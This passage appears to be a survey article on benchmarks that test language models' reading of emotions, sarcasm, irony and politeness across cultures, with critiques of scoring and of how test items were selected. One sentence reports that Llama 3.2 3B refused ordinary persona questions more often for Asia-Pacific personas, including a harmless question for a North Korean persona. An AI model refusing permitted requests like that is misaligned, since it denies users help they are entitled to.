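| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| Aya Vision 32B | 43.9 | 52.8 | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 42.6 | 57.2 | 33.5 | 36.1 |
| Aya Vision 8B | 39.6 | 46.0 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 36.7 | 52.4 | 29.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.6 | 49.7 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| Pixtral 12B | 35.4 | 42.4 | 33.2 | 30.0 |
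| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6 | 43.0 | – | 31.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.2 | 40.0 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Aya 101 | 30.5 | 33.5 | 33.1 | – |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 27.9 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 27.8 | 46.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a weak guide to the models people use at the end of 2026. The averages are also a little rough. Gemini's seven language scores average 48.5%, not the printed 47.3%, and the averages for models that support fewer languages cover fewer scores.

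Fifteen of the 17 models scored highest in English, and Japanese was often among their lowest-scoring languages. Japanese speakers chose embarrassment for 326 of the 1,166 text scenarios, far more than speakers of most other languages. A program that always answered "embarrassment" would score 28% in Japanese, almost as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and higher than two of the other models.

Vague labels can't explain all of the models' errors. Dai and colleagues had two new native speakers per language label a sample of items, and their answers matched the reference labels with an average F1 of 0.75 in Japanese and 0.81 in English text. F1 and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but people clearly did much better than the models. The single-label format does count some reasonable answers as wrong, since about 79% of the text items also had a valid minority label. When the team accepted either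 of the two most popular emotions, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.76 in English but only 0.59 in Japanese.

### Prediction propensity and quadrant bias

Accuracy does not show which way a model errs, so Dai and colleagues added two measures. Prediction propensity compares how often a model gives an emotion with how often people do:

ρₑ = N(ŷ = e) / N(y = e)

Here N(ŷ = e) is the number of items for which the model answers with emotion e, and N(y = e) is the number for which e is the reference label. Suppose people label 50 of 1,000 items as anger and the model answers "anger" 100 times. Its propensity for anger is 100 / 50 = 2, so it reports anger twice as often as it should. A value of 1 does not guarantee accuracy, because the model could answer "anger" 50 times and be wrong every time. The ratio is also unstable for rare emotions such as pain, which is the label for only about ten text items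 per language, so a few extra answers can double the ratio.

On the text items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a propensity of 2.8 for anger, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of 3.0 for amusement. All 17 models had propensities below 1 for embarrassment.

Quadrant bias uses the scales of valence and arousal. The team sorted the 14 emotions into four groups, by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant and high or low in arousal, and calculated for each group q:

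β_q = [N(ŷ ∈ q) − N(y ∈ q)] / N × 100%

N is the total number of items. The following example has 1,000 items, with labels in roughly the same mix as CEDAR's text items.

| Group | Emotions | Labels | Model's answers | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, high arousal | amusement, happiness, surprise | 200 | 260 | +6% |
| Unpleasant, high arousal | anger, disgust, fear, pain | 150 | 250 | +10% |
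| Unpleasant, low arousal | embarrassment, sadness | 250 | 190 | −6% |
| Pleasant, low arousal | awe, contentment, desire, relief, sympathy | 400 | 300 | −10% |

The four figures must add up to zero because each extra answer in one group means one fewer in another. This model gives high-arousal answers to 51% of the items, compared with 35% for people.

### The tilt towards high arousal

Most of the real models err in the same direction as this invented one. On text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2 gave too many unpleasant high-arousal answers (+10.6% and +16.8%), while GPT-4o gave too many pleasant high-arousal answers (+14.2%). A summariser with the same bias might describe a contented customer as delighted or an embarrassed employee as angry.

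The size of the tilt depends on how emotions are sorted by arousal, and some of that sorting is debatable. Dai and colleagues count awe, desire and embarrassment as low-arousal. Based on the published propensities, counting them as high-arousal would roughly halve the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and turn Qwen2-VL-72B's into a small deficit. GPT-4o also answered "happiness" 85% more often than people did and "contentment" 40% less often. Many of those answers may be near misses, since the two words are similar but fall in different groups.

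Some of the tilt is probably cultural, because the models' biases cluster close to zero in English and spread much further in the other languages. Models may be answering as an English speaker would whatever the language, which would fit the 2023 findings. In Japanese text, the typical shortfall in unpleasant low-arousal answers is about 20 points, and much of that must come from models choosing embarrassment too rarely, given how often Japanese speakers chose it. Another possible explanation is that writers name strong feelings more often than quiet ones, so models see more of them in training. Nobody has tested either explanation on these items.

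### Why CEDAR scores do not estimate everyday accuracy

The team's story selection makes the test much harder than ordinary use. Suppose there are 100 stories that speakers of all seven languages would call a relief. For 90 of them, a model playing a speaker of each language guesses relief every time. For the other ten, it guesses relief in four languages and fear in three. The filter removes the 90 because the guesses do not vary, and keeps the ten. The model is right about 96% of the time over all 100 stories, but 57% of the time on the ten that remain.

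Real stories are less clear-cut, and the filter also finds cases where cultures truly differ, as the team intended. But it cannot separate these from cases where the models' role-play went wrong, so a story can pass even if people in different cultures agree about it. Spanish speakers, for example, called a summons to a courthouse frightening, while speakers of the other six languages all chose awe.

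Selection could also have widened the gaps between languages. If the models made their odd guesses mostly when playing Japanese or Swahili speakers, the surviving stories would be the ones on which models are weakest in those languages. Selection may also have added to the high-arousal tilt. About two thirds of the human labels on text items are low in arousal, so some stories were probably selected because a model guessed a higher-arousal emotion.

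Two of the three models that did the guessing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also among the 17 tested. Gemini came first, although its role in the selection could have put it at a disadvantage. In the test, unlike in the selection step, models answered in each language without being told to play a native speaker. The other 15 models had no part in the selection, but models trained on similar text probably share many weaknesses.

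CEDAR is therefore good for finding the kinds of situations a model misreads. An auditor who wants to know how often a model misreads customers should draw a random sample of real messages and have in-group annotators label them.

### A reversed result for European Americans

A model can also be wrong about a culture that its training data covers well. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six models with a 2024 human study by Cristina Salvador and colleagues, in which 598 European American and Latin American participants rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. The emotions included engaging ones, such as friendliness and guilt, which tie a person to others, and disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, which assert the person's independence. Latin Americans gave higher ratings to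 the engaging emotions, and European Americans gave higher ratings to the disengaging ones.

The researchers then told each model to answer as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile, and asked each question 190 times. With 48 questions, three personas and six models, this produced 164,160 answers. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1.

All six models portrayed European Americans as expressing engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, the reverse of the human result. The models matched the human result for Latin Americans, but this is little evidence of cultural understanding, since they gave the same answer for every group.

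Both groups of people expressed friendliness and closeness more than pride and self-esteem, and both expressed disengaging negative emotions more than engaging ones. The gap between the negative emotions was larger among European Americans than in the other group, and the gap between the positive emotions was smaller. Most of the models seem to have gone wrong by having their American persona express especially high levels of friendliness and closeness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that this comes from preference training, which may reward a warm manner, but they did not test this.

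The paper's text gives guilt as an example of an engaging emotion and anger as a disengaging one, but its table of emotions reverses them. The text is almost certainly right, because guilt draws people to repair a relationship, which fits the definition of an engaging emotion, and a later passage again groups guilt with shame as engaging. If the team had used the table's grouping in its calculations, the comparison would be unsound. But they ran the same calculations on the human data and recovered all the original findings, which would be unlikely with guilt and anger swapped, so the mistake is probably confined to the table.

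The models' answers also clustered much more tightly than people's. The researchers measured this with the effective number of scale points:

N_eff = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers at point i. If half the answers are 4 and half are 5, N_eff is 2, and if all six points are equally common, it is 6. For the American persona the models averaged 2.8, compared with 4.9 for the human participants. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, did not help most models.

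Some clustering is expected, because 190 runs of one prompt lack the separate histories of 190 people. It is still a problem for anyone who uses a model to stand in for a population. The models also resembled each other (an average correlation of 0.72) more than they resembled people (0.47), so pooling several models would not restore the missing variety.

### The writer's culture and the reader's

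Persona prompts are an easy way to see what a model associates with a nationality. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) prompted four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2 9B, to answer as people from 110 countries. For each persona, the model named the emotion that person would feel in response to each of 7,665 descriptions of emotional events. The descriptions came from ISEAR, an international survey that asked about 3,000 people, mostly students, to recall times they felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt.

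Because every persona read the same events, any difference between them comes from the nationality in the prompt. The models attributed more shame to Asia-Pacific personas and more fear and joy to African ones. For "After a big fight with my parents", Gemma answered "anger" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian. Llama 3.2 3B refused to answer more often for Asia-Pacific personas (6.0%, against 3.3% to 3.8% for other regions). When given a North Korean persona, it refused to say how it would feel about getting into a crowded bus.

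Kamruzzaman and colleagues call these patterns stereotypes, and they probably are, but the survey cannot show how far they depart from the truth. It was designed to collect nearly equal numbers of events for each emotion, so it cannot show whether shame is more common in Japan than in Brazil. Each model also gave hundreds of thousands of answers, so even tiny differences will be statistically significant.

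The survey can show whether a model identifies the emotion that the respondent was writing about. When each persona read events from its own country, the four models' average accuracy for joy was between 85% and 98%. For shame, it ranged from 20% in Australia and the United States to 65% in Malawi. Because the persona and the respondent always came from the same country, these figures don't show whether the models play Australians badly or Australian accounts of shame are hard to recognise.

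Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, separated the writer's country from the reader's. They took 350 ISEAR events from each of 15 countries, 50 per emotion, and had six models read every event as a person from each of those countries. This produced 472,500 answers, covering every pairing of writer's and reader's country for each model.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended far more on the writer's country than on the country of the reader it was asked to play. Averaged over all reader personas, accuracy ranged from 0.62 on events from China to 0.80 on those from Austria and Malawi. Averaged over all writers, it stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 for every persona. Matching the persona's country to the writer's did not help overall, as the 15 matched pairs averaged 0.74, the same as all pairs. The one clear exception was China, where the Chinese persona scored 0.67 on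 Chinese events, compared with the average of 0.62 across personas.

A simple Western bias does not explain the ranking of writers' countries either. GPT-4o did better on events from Malawi (0.80), Honduras (0.79) and India (0.78) than on those from the United States (0.73) or Sweden (0.69). Chinese events were hard for other models too, with average accuracy as low as 0.46 for Mistral. This may reflect Chinese ways of describing emotion, but all the texts are in English, many of them translated, and respondents or translators from some countries may have written less clearly.

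The study has no human readers, which limits what it can show about interpretation. The researchers ask the model what the persona would feel in the event, but score the answer against what the writer felt. An Indian persona that names a different emotion from the Chinese writer may be accurately describing how an Indian would feel. To find out, researchers would have to ask Indians to read the events Chinese writers described and say how they would feel. For now, the practical lesson for an auditor is to break down a model's errors by who wrote the text. Telling the model to read as a compatriot of the writer is unlikely to fix much by itself.

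### Do the results survive a change of format?

A serious objection to all these tests is that a model's answers to survey questions depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of the words. Though neither change affects the meaning, the answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

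They also showed how a missing option can produce a finding. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, using questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking with a forced choice. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it for every pair of countries. (This does not prove that the model has no preference, since developers may have trained it to avoid such comparisons whenever it can.)

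Emotion tests have a somewhat firmer basis than opinion surveys, because Mexicans can say how Mexicans feel, whereas a survey of a model's values assumes that the model has values. But format affects emotion tests too. CEDAR forces a choice among 14 emotions. CULEMO allows "neutral", which was the most common answer in at least three of its six countries. Some of CEDAR's labels may therefore be only the closest available option for situations that stir little emotion in most people.

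Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeated part of their study using forced choices between two options instead of ratings, and one finding largely held up. Five of the six models still portrayed European Americans as favouring engaging emotions, though GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1 did so only about 55% of the time. The finding about overall expressiveness did not hold up. The human participants from Latin America had been more expressive than the European Americans. Only Mistral and Qwen reproduced this difference with ratings, whereas only the other four models did with forced choices.

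Persona results may depend on the prompt to a similar degree. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer opinion questions as people from 15 countries and measured how far the answers were from real ones. With a standard persona prompt, the distance between models and people was 6.1 times the average distance between people in different countries. A prompt they optimised using example answers cut this to 1.9 times. That result is still poor, but testing only the first prompt would have made the models look much worse.

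Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance and trying to overturn one's own results, but they do not conclude that such evaluations are worthless. For an audit of emotion reading, that means asking each question in several formats, at least with the options reversed, with and without "neutral", and as an open question. To test for bias, the auditor checks whether the gap between groups persists across formats. Suppose a model scores 60% on American messages and 50% on Indian ones, and reversing the options lowers these to 52% and 43%. Both scores have dropped, but the gap has only narrowed from ten points to nine. If the reversed scores had been 52% and 51%, the auditor would have found that the original gap came from the question format.

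## Testing irony, sarcasm and mock politeness

Irony tests usually give the model something a person wrote and ask what the writer meant, so they measure misreading more directly than most emotion tests do. No single word marks a sentence as ironic. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that "Yeah, right" can express agreement or contempt. Someone who posts "The sun is out and I am at work yay" is complaining. To see this, a reader has to work out what the words literally mean, how that clashes with the situation, what the writer's attitude is, and what the writer expects readers to know already.

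Every step depends on cultural knowledge. A reader who doesn't know that an "eshay" is a kind of Australian lout can't understand even the literal meaning. The clash in the sunshine post depends on a sunny day being a treat, and Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025; not the Singh behind VakyArth) suggest in *Nek Minit* that speakers of Indian English may not see any sarcasm in it. Signals of attitude can also be local. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself mark sarcasm in Nigeria, and a model that hasn't learned this might mistake the switch for friendliness.

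The shared knowledge can be very specific. *SEAF* (2026), a paper on detecting sarcasm in posts with pictures, describes a post about an invented pardon for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. To get the joke, a reader has to know that President Biden pardoned his own son in December 2024, and that Kennedy had admitted a few months earlier to leaving a dead bear in Central Park. A model trained before these events would miss the point unless someone supplied the background.

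### The model that always answers "no"

Researchers mainly test for irony by asking a model whether a text is ironic, what type of irony it contains, why it is ironic, or how particular people would label it. Yes/no questions are the easiest to score, but the scores can be very misleading because most posts are not ironic.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are ironic. A model that answers "no" every time is right about the other 800, so its accuracy is 80%, although it has not found a single ironic post. F1, the score that combines precision and recall, exposes this. In terms of counts, it is

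F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP (true positives) is the number of ironic posts the model finds, FP (false positives) is the number of sincere posts it calls ironic, and FN (false negatives) is the number of ironic posts it misses. Always answering "no" gives 0 / (0 + 0 + 200) = 0.

| Model | Irony found | Irony missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
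| Always "yes" | 200 | 0 | 800 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Reads the posts, with some errors | 140 | 60 | 140 | 80% | 0.58 |

F1 can also mislead, because always answering "yes" scores 0.33 here and would score 0.67 if half the posts were ironic. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows how common irony is in the test.

Both problems appear in Couto Seller, Sanz Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices*. They tested small models available in March 2025 on tweets from Spain and on machine translations into Catalan, Basque, Galician and Portuguese. Some models almost always answered "no". Ministral-8B had the highest accuracy of any model in Galician, 66%, but an F1 of 0.02.

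The team sensibly relied on F1 instead and named Mistral Small 3 the best model, with scores between 0.48 and 0.53. But judging from Ministral's result, about a third of the tweets are ironic, so always answering "yes" would score about 0.5. None of these models seems to have been very good at the task.

### Types and explanations

A model can detect sarcasm but misidentify its target. In *CFMS*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,796 posts from Chinese social media, each with text and an image, and asked models to name the target of any sarcasm. InternVL2.5-8B, a small Chinese model, detected 94% of the sarcastic posts but named the right target for only 40%. GPT-4o detected 96% and named the right target for 71%. A model that detects mockery in a post could still write a summary that misstates who is being mocked.

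Identifying the type of sarcasm is harder still. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) sorted 690 lines from television comedies into seven types of sarcasm, such as deadpan, self-deprecating and "polite" (insincere compliments), plus a non-sarcastic category. They averaged F1 over the categories, so rare types counted as much as common ones. Gemini 2.5 scored highest, at 0.37. A trained person who relabelled the lines scored 0.67, so some of the difficulty lies in the categories themselves. For "brooding" sarcasm, which is frustration masked by politeness, that person matched the reference label only 39% of the time.

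Prompts that improved recognition of sarcasm tended to reduce accuracy on other lines. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was prompted to reason step by step, it recognised 10% of the polite sarcasm and 91% of the lines that were not sarcastic. When it was prompted to compare the emotion of the line with that of the scene, it recognised 33% of the polite sarcasm but only 66% of the lines that were not sarcastic. The second prompt seems to have made the model more likely to label any line as sarcastic.

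All five models also called one piece of banter "obnoxious sarcasm". In it, a character who has caught his friend lying asks about a walk down "Liars' Lane", then explains that liars often go there, "Like you, you big liar!" The tone is playful, but he is sincerely accusing his friend of lying, so the line is not sarcastic.

Explanations show the most about what a model understood, but they are the hardest to score. Singh, Srirag and Joshi had GPT-4o compare each model's explanation with a human-written one. This method is cheap, but GPT-4o may share the model's misreadings, and it could mark down a good explanation that differs from the human one.

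### Missed irony and false alarms

A model can take irony literally or see irony in a sincere remark, and F1 weights these errors equally. In CFMS, GPT-4o missed only 4% of the sarcastic posts, but its precision of 61% implies that it also flagged about half of the sincere ones as sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar results. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, which had a recall of 97% and a precision of 59% on a separate set of posts with pictures.

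At GPT-4o's rates, a stream of 1,000 posts with 200 sarcastic ones would produce about 193 correct detections and 409 false alarms, so about two out of three alarms would be wrong. Real streams might produce somewhat fewer false alarms, because the CFMS team found its posts by searching for words such as "sarcasm" and "irony", and the sincere posts in those results probably look more sarcastic than most.

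The prompt may also be part of the cause. It combined the question of whether a post was sarcastic with requests for the target and an explanation, which suggests that there is sarcasm to explain. When GPT-4o drafted the reference labels, which students later corrected, its instructions were to answer "not sarcastic" when unsure. The test prompt did not include that instruction.

Which error matters more depends on how people use the model. In moderation, false alarms, where the program classifies sincere text as ironic, are usually worse than missed irony. If the program classifies a sincere threat as a joke, the threat stays online and the person it targets may be in danger. A joke classified as sincere may be deleted, but the writer can appeal. This balance can change if the deletions fall mostly on one community, as they might if the program classified African American banter as hostile.

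In replies to customers, missing irony is worse than seeing it where there is none. Someone who writes "Great, you've lost my parcel again" and receives a cheerful thank-you will be angrier. A needless apology to a customer who was sincerely pleased is odd but does little harm. GPT-4o's readiness to see sarcasm would therefore be more tolerable in a customer service assistant than in a moderator, where it would be a serious fault.

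### Sarcasm in varieties of English

Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *BESSTIE*, compared sarcasm detection across Australian, British and Indian English, using Reddit comments from forums such as "melbourne" and "IndiaSpeaks". They fine-tuned nine models on labelled comments from each variety, then tested them on other comments from the same variety. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sarcastic and sincere comments. A model that labels every comment sincere still gets some credit, because it does well on the sincere comments.

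| | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that are sarcastic | 42% | 22% | 13% |
| Average macro-F1 of the nine models | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 of always answering "no" | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The last row follows from the first. It makes the Indian English result look worse than the small gap in average scores suggests, because the models beat the trivial strategy by 0.25 in Australian English but by only about 0.09 in Indian English.

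The Australian training set contained about 740 sarcastic comments, while the British and Indian sets had about 220 each. The British and Indian scores are close, so the number of examples may explain much of the Australian lead, and the results don't show that Indian sarcasm is inherently harder for models. One annotator per variety supplied nearly all the labels. When a second person relabelled 50 texts, kappa for sarcasm was between 0.47 and 0.63, so another annotator might have produced noticeably different scores.

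There is better evidence that sarcasm differs between language varieties. Training a Mistral model on one variety made it better at detecting sarcasm in that variety and worse in the others. Sentiment detection, which relies less on local conventions, transferred much better between varieties.

Singh, Srirag and Joshi tested models on 150 sarcastic texts per variety of English, without training them further. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025, detected the sarcasm in 97% of the American texts, 70% of the Australian and 59% of the Indian ones. When it missed the sarcasm in Australian texts, it usually classified them as not sarcastic. With Indian texts, it more often classified them as needing more context. This failure is much safer because a program can respond by asking a person or looking something up. When the researchers let the model search the web, these responses fell from 43 to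 4 and its score on Indian texts rose to 85%.

Telling the model where a text came from barely helped, just as persona prompts barely helped in the emotion tests. A five-step prompt raised the scores to 94% for Australian and 91% for Indian texts, but every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that called everything sarcastic would have scored 100%. One of the five steps also has the model draft an explanation of the sarcasm before deciding whether the text is sarcastic. Without a test on sincere posts, it isn't clear whether the prompt improves understanding or just produces more false alarms. The American texts also came from a dataset public since 2022, so Gemma may have seen some of them in training.

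### Comparing languages

CFMS includes a smaller comparison of 200 Chinese and 200 English posts, labelled for both sarcasm and metaphor. InternVL2.5-8B beat GPT-4o on Chinese metaphor, with an F1 of 0.64 against 0.56, but GPT-4o led on English sarcasm, with 0.81 against 0.63. Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that a model's performance depends heavily on the culture its training data came from.

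This may well be true, but the metaphor scores are poor evidence for it. Only 73 of the 200 Chinese posts contained a metaphor, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.53. GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 together imply that it answered "yes" to 190 posts. InternVL was more selective, but its accuracy of 64% was no better than always answering "no". The human annotators also struggled, with a kappa for metaphor of only about 0.15 before the team selected the posts on which they agreed.

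GPT-4o's lead in English sarcasm is more convincing, because half of the English posts were sarcastic and GPT-4o also had the higher accuracy, 79% against 70%. But the English posts came from old Twitter archives and were not translations of the Chinese ones, so the scores in the two languages are not directly comparable.

Translation makes the content comparable but may remove what was local about it. *Irony Detection in Urdu Text* (Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) translated 1,950 English Reddit comments into Urdu and kept the English labels. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.95 after further training, by far the highest score in this section. This shows that a model can recognise irony from English Reddit comments after translation into Urdu. The study did not test whether it would recognise irony that Urdu speakers write for each other.

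The test was probably also easy. A much simpler program, which averaged the vectors of all the words in a comment and so ignored their order, scored 0.89. That score would be surprising if the task required working out what the writer meant. The ironic and sincere comments in this collection more likely differ in vocabulary or topic, and the programs learned that difference.

### Mock politeness in Chinese

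Mock politeness is polite wording with hostile intent. It differs from ritual politeness, in which an insincere offer can be friendly. *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a man who arrives late at a barbecue restaurant. A friend remarks that such a busy man shows huge respect just by gracing the place with his presence. A model that takes this at face value may report a warm greeting, much as models did with the Punjabi aunt and her VIP.

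The researchers asked six models to classify 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. With a plain instruction, accuracy was as follows:

- DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Doubao-Seed-1.6, 86%
- Kimi K2, 82%
- GPT-5.1, 81%
- Qwen-Turbo, 78%
- Qwen-Max, 72%

The team examined Kimi's errors in detail and found that it mistook mock politeness for genuine politeness in 8 to 10 of the 100 dialogues. If the three categories are about the same size, that is roughly 24% to 30% of the mock-polite dialogues. Kimi had little trouble recognizing open rudeness. Adding definitions that told the model to look for a mismatch between form and context reduced the confusion.

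The paper concludes that Chinese models do better than American ones, but GPT-5.1 was the only American model tested, and it beat two of the five Chinese ones. With 100 dialogues, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

The labels are a bigger worry, because a language model wrote two fifths of the dialogues and the paper does not report who labelled them or how well the labellers agreed. Giving GPT-5.1 one example of each category lowered its accuracy from 81% to 70%. The drop might reflect a weakness in the model, but the example of plain impoliteness was a courteous exchange from a palace drama that the paper itself describes as sarcasm, and a careful reader could call it mock polite.

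### Predicting who will see the irony

People who speak the same language often disagree about what is ironic, and some corpora keep every annotator's answer so that researchers can study the disagreement. EPIC, which Simona Frenda and colleagues released in 2023, contains 3,000 post-and-reply pairs from Reddit and Twitter. People from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States judged whether the replies were ironic. MultiPICo extends the approach to 18,778 pairs in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. About five of its 506 annotators labelled each pair, and the corpus records details such as their age, gender, nationality and ethnicity.

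The LeWiDi-2025 competition used MultiPICo to test whether systems could predict an individual annotator's answers. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 31.6% error rate from always guessing the most common label. It was the only system that did significantly better than this guess. The gains were clearer when systems predicted the overall spread of answers.

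Sarcasm in English was easier to predict. On a corpus of replies that people had rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6, the best system's average error was 16% of the scale, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common rating.

Examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped the winning team, but knowing the annotator's background did not help much. Another team, using an older kind of model, did find nationality and ethnicity useful. The winning team's result fits the earlier finding that group identity is a poor guide to how an individual will label. An auditor should be wary of a system that claims to predict how "Indian readers" will take a joke. The competition included no new annotators, so even the best results apply only to people whose earlier answers the system had seen.

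*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that came second overall by showing GPT-4o ten of an annotator's past labels. The team noticed that models often predicted unanimous agreement where people were divided. In one exchange, someone recalls living for a day on annas and paise, and another person replies, "How old are you?" Most annotators called the reply ironic, but the models treated it as an ordinary question. A reader who knows that India gave up the anna in 1957 is more likely to take the reply as a joke about the first person's age.

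### Results from late 2026

Almost all the scores above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do. The few newer results are for rather different tasks. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if single sentences of Romanian news were satirical after software had replaced some of the words with English, German, French or Italian ones. Without further training, Google's Gemma 4 31B reached a macro-F1 of 0.68, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.70. Further training raised Gemma's score to 0.78 on the main test set and 0.73 on a smaller set that people had checked.

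These scores are modest, but the test leaves out much of the context a human reader would use. It replaces people's names with tags, so the model can't tell whom a sentence mocks, and it gives no surrounding article. The 391 sentences in the smaller set are variants of at most 50 originals, so a few unusual originals could shift that set's scores.

*SEAF* reports a more encouraging result for detecting sarcasm in posts with pictures. One model writes notes describing the post and giving background facts, without judging whether it is sarcastic. A separate detector, trained for the task, then uses these notes. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 to 0.86, depending on which model wrote them. Supplying the missing knowledge may therefore be practical, though a detector trained on one collection of posts could fail on another community's jokes.

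Neither result settles how well the best general models now understand irony in conversation. An auditor could find out with fairly little effort by rerunning BESSTIE or CFMS on a current model, adding recent posts that it cannot have seen in training, and counting missed irony and sincere posts misread as ironic separately for each community.

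## Testing politeness and indirect speech

Politeness, like irony, often leads people to say things they don't mean. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explained this in terms of face, roughly the standing that people want to keep in the eyes of others. A demand or a refusal threatens the listener's face, and indirect wording reduces the threat. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, point out that this account suits English better than Korean or Japanese, in which politeness depends more on rank and age. In those languages, even a direct order can be polite if the speaker uses the right honorifics. A model that has learned mostly English politeness conventions might therefore take a ritual offer literally or misread an ordinary Korean request as rude.

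### The taxi driver's offer

Taarof is the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people often do not mean their offers, refusals and compliments literally. At the end of a ride, for example, an Iranian taxi driver may tell his passenger, "Be my guest this time." He still expects the fare, and a passenger who thanks him and gets out instead of insisting on paying has misread him.

Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built TaarofBench, a set of 450 short role plays, to test whether models respond as Iranians would. Each scenario has six parts:

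I = {E, Rᵤ, Rₘ, C, U, Aₑₓₚ}

E is the setting (a taxi in Iran), Rᵤ is the user's role (the driver), Rₘ is the model's role (the passenger), C is the background (the ride is over), U is what the user says, and Aₑₓₚ is the behaviour Persian etiquette calls for (insisting on paying). The model receives everything except Aₑₓₚ and replies in its own words. GPT-4 then judges whether the reply meets the expectation. Its judgements agreed with human ones on 94% of a small sample.

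The team took the expectations from academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed them. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. In one, a boss who is pouring himself coffee offers the employee a cup, which the employee should at first decline. In the other 30%, taarof is inappropriate. In one of these, an employee who has brought a traditional tea for everyone offers some to the CEO, and declining could seem disrespectful. Both scenarios involve the offer of a drink, so a model that always declines drinks will fail the second.

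(The paper's counts do not quite add up. It describes 100 original scenarios with two variants each, which would make 300. The published scores for one model, DeepSeek V3, also fit a share of at most about 65% for the scenarios that call for taarof.)

### Telling directness from general weakness

Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B with further training on Persian text. All five date from 2024, and there seem to be no published scores for 2026 models. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people in three groups of 11. One group was heritage speakers, who learned Persian from their families but grew up outside Iran.

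| Who answered | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models failed mostly where the right answer was indirect, as one would expect if they took people at their word. A general weakness at role play or social situations is unlikely to be the cause, because it should have made them do badly on both kinds of scenario. With only the first column, it would be hard to tell these explanations apart, and with only the second, the models would have looked about as competent as native speakers.

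Testing both kinds of scenario can also reveal the opposite fault, using taarof where it is out of place. A model that performed taarof flawlessly in every scenario would wrongly refuse the CEO's tea, but it would still score 65% to 70% overall, well above the best real score, DeepSeek V3's 56.2%. An auditor should therefore report the scores for the two kinds separately, especially after trying to teach a model the custom.

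The gap between the two columns somewhat exaggerates the models' bias, since even non-Iranians found the cases where taarof was not expected much easier. In those cases, accepting an offer with thanks is an easy default. Comparing the models with native speakers on each kind of case is fairer. The models scored at least 40 points lower where taarof was expected, and between 15 points lower and 2 points higher where it was not. The human scores are rough because each group had only 11 people, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

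The models scored about as well as non-Iranians, some of whom also took ritual phrases literally. In one scenario, a host presses chocolate on a guest who has already declined, and says, "I won't take no for an answer." A non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Persian custom calls for the guest to take a piece out of respect, even without intending to eat it.

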